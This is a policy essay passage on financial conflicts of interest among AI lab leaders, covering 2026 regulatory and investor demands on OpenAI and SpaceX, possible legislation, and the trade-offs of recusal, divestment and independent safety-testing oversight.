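The main demands in 2026 were for disclosure. In May, ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC that it "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a listing, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) also urged the SEC to make sure investors understood OpenAI's conflicts of interest.

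The attorneys general also complained that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he owns no shares directly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Infinity Compliance republished as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. That is a reasonable worry for a pension fund, but the obvious remedy, giving him a large stake in OpenAI, would also give him a stronger reason to release models early.

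SpaceX faced a similar demand. SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC on 16 June that the company's filing didn't mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had listed four days earlier, so the complaint came too late to help people who bought in the offering. The departures are relevant to safety because an AI lab's founders are among the people best placed to object to a bad decision there.

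Legislation could go further. The House Oversight Committee told Altman that its inquiry would inform possible laws on conflicts of interest and auditing at nonprofits and start-ups. It is unclear whether a bill has followed. A law limited to those organisations could cover OpenAI but not SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, whose leaders may have similar conflicts.

It is also unclear how far AI safety laws and the labs' own safety frameworks deal with leaders' investments. But if a lab put its recusal terms in the risk plan that California's law requires it to publish and follow, breaking them could become a legal problem instead of a private matter for its board.

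### Would the rules cost too much?

Strict rules might drive away talented people. OpenAI lost Reid Hoffman as a director because he wanted to keep investing in AI start-ups. Wealthy people accept federal jobs with stricter rules, but they usually serve for only a few years and can postpone the tax on a forced sale. A founder who expects to run a lab for decades may be less willing to sell. A ban on new investments wouldn't force founders to sell what they already own, so it is a more realistic place to start.

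After Enron, Senate investigators recommended banning all deals between a company and businesses its leaders partly own. A lab that adopted this ban could also lose a good supplier, which could be serious where there are only a few. Recusal and divestment avoid this loss, because the lab can still buy from the supplier.

The strongest objection is that focusing on outside holdings distracts from the larger incentive that leaders have from their shares in the lab itself. Rules about suppliers would not change that incentive, and forcing founders to sell their shares could give control to investors who care less about safety.

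Some of the recusal terms would still help. Testers who report straight to directors with no shares in the lab can warn them about a dangerous model, whether the chief executive's money is in a power company or in the lab. A lab could adopt this reporting rule for every major release without first working out which holding might be influencing whom.
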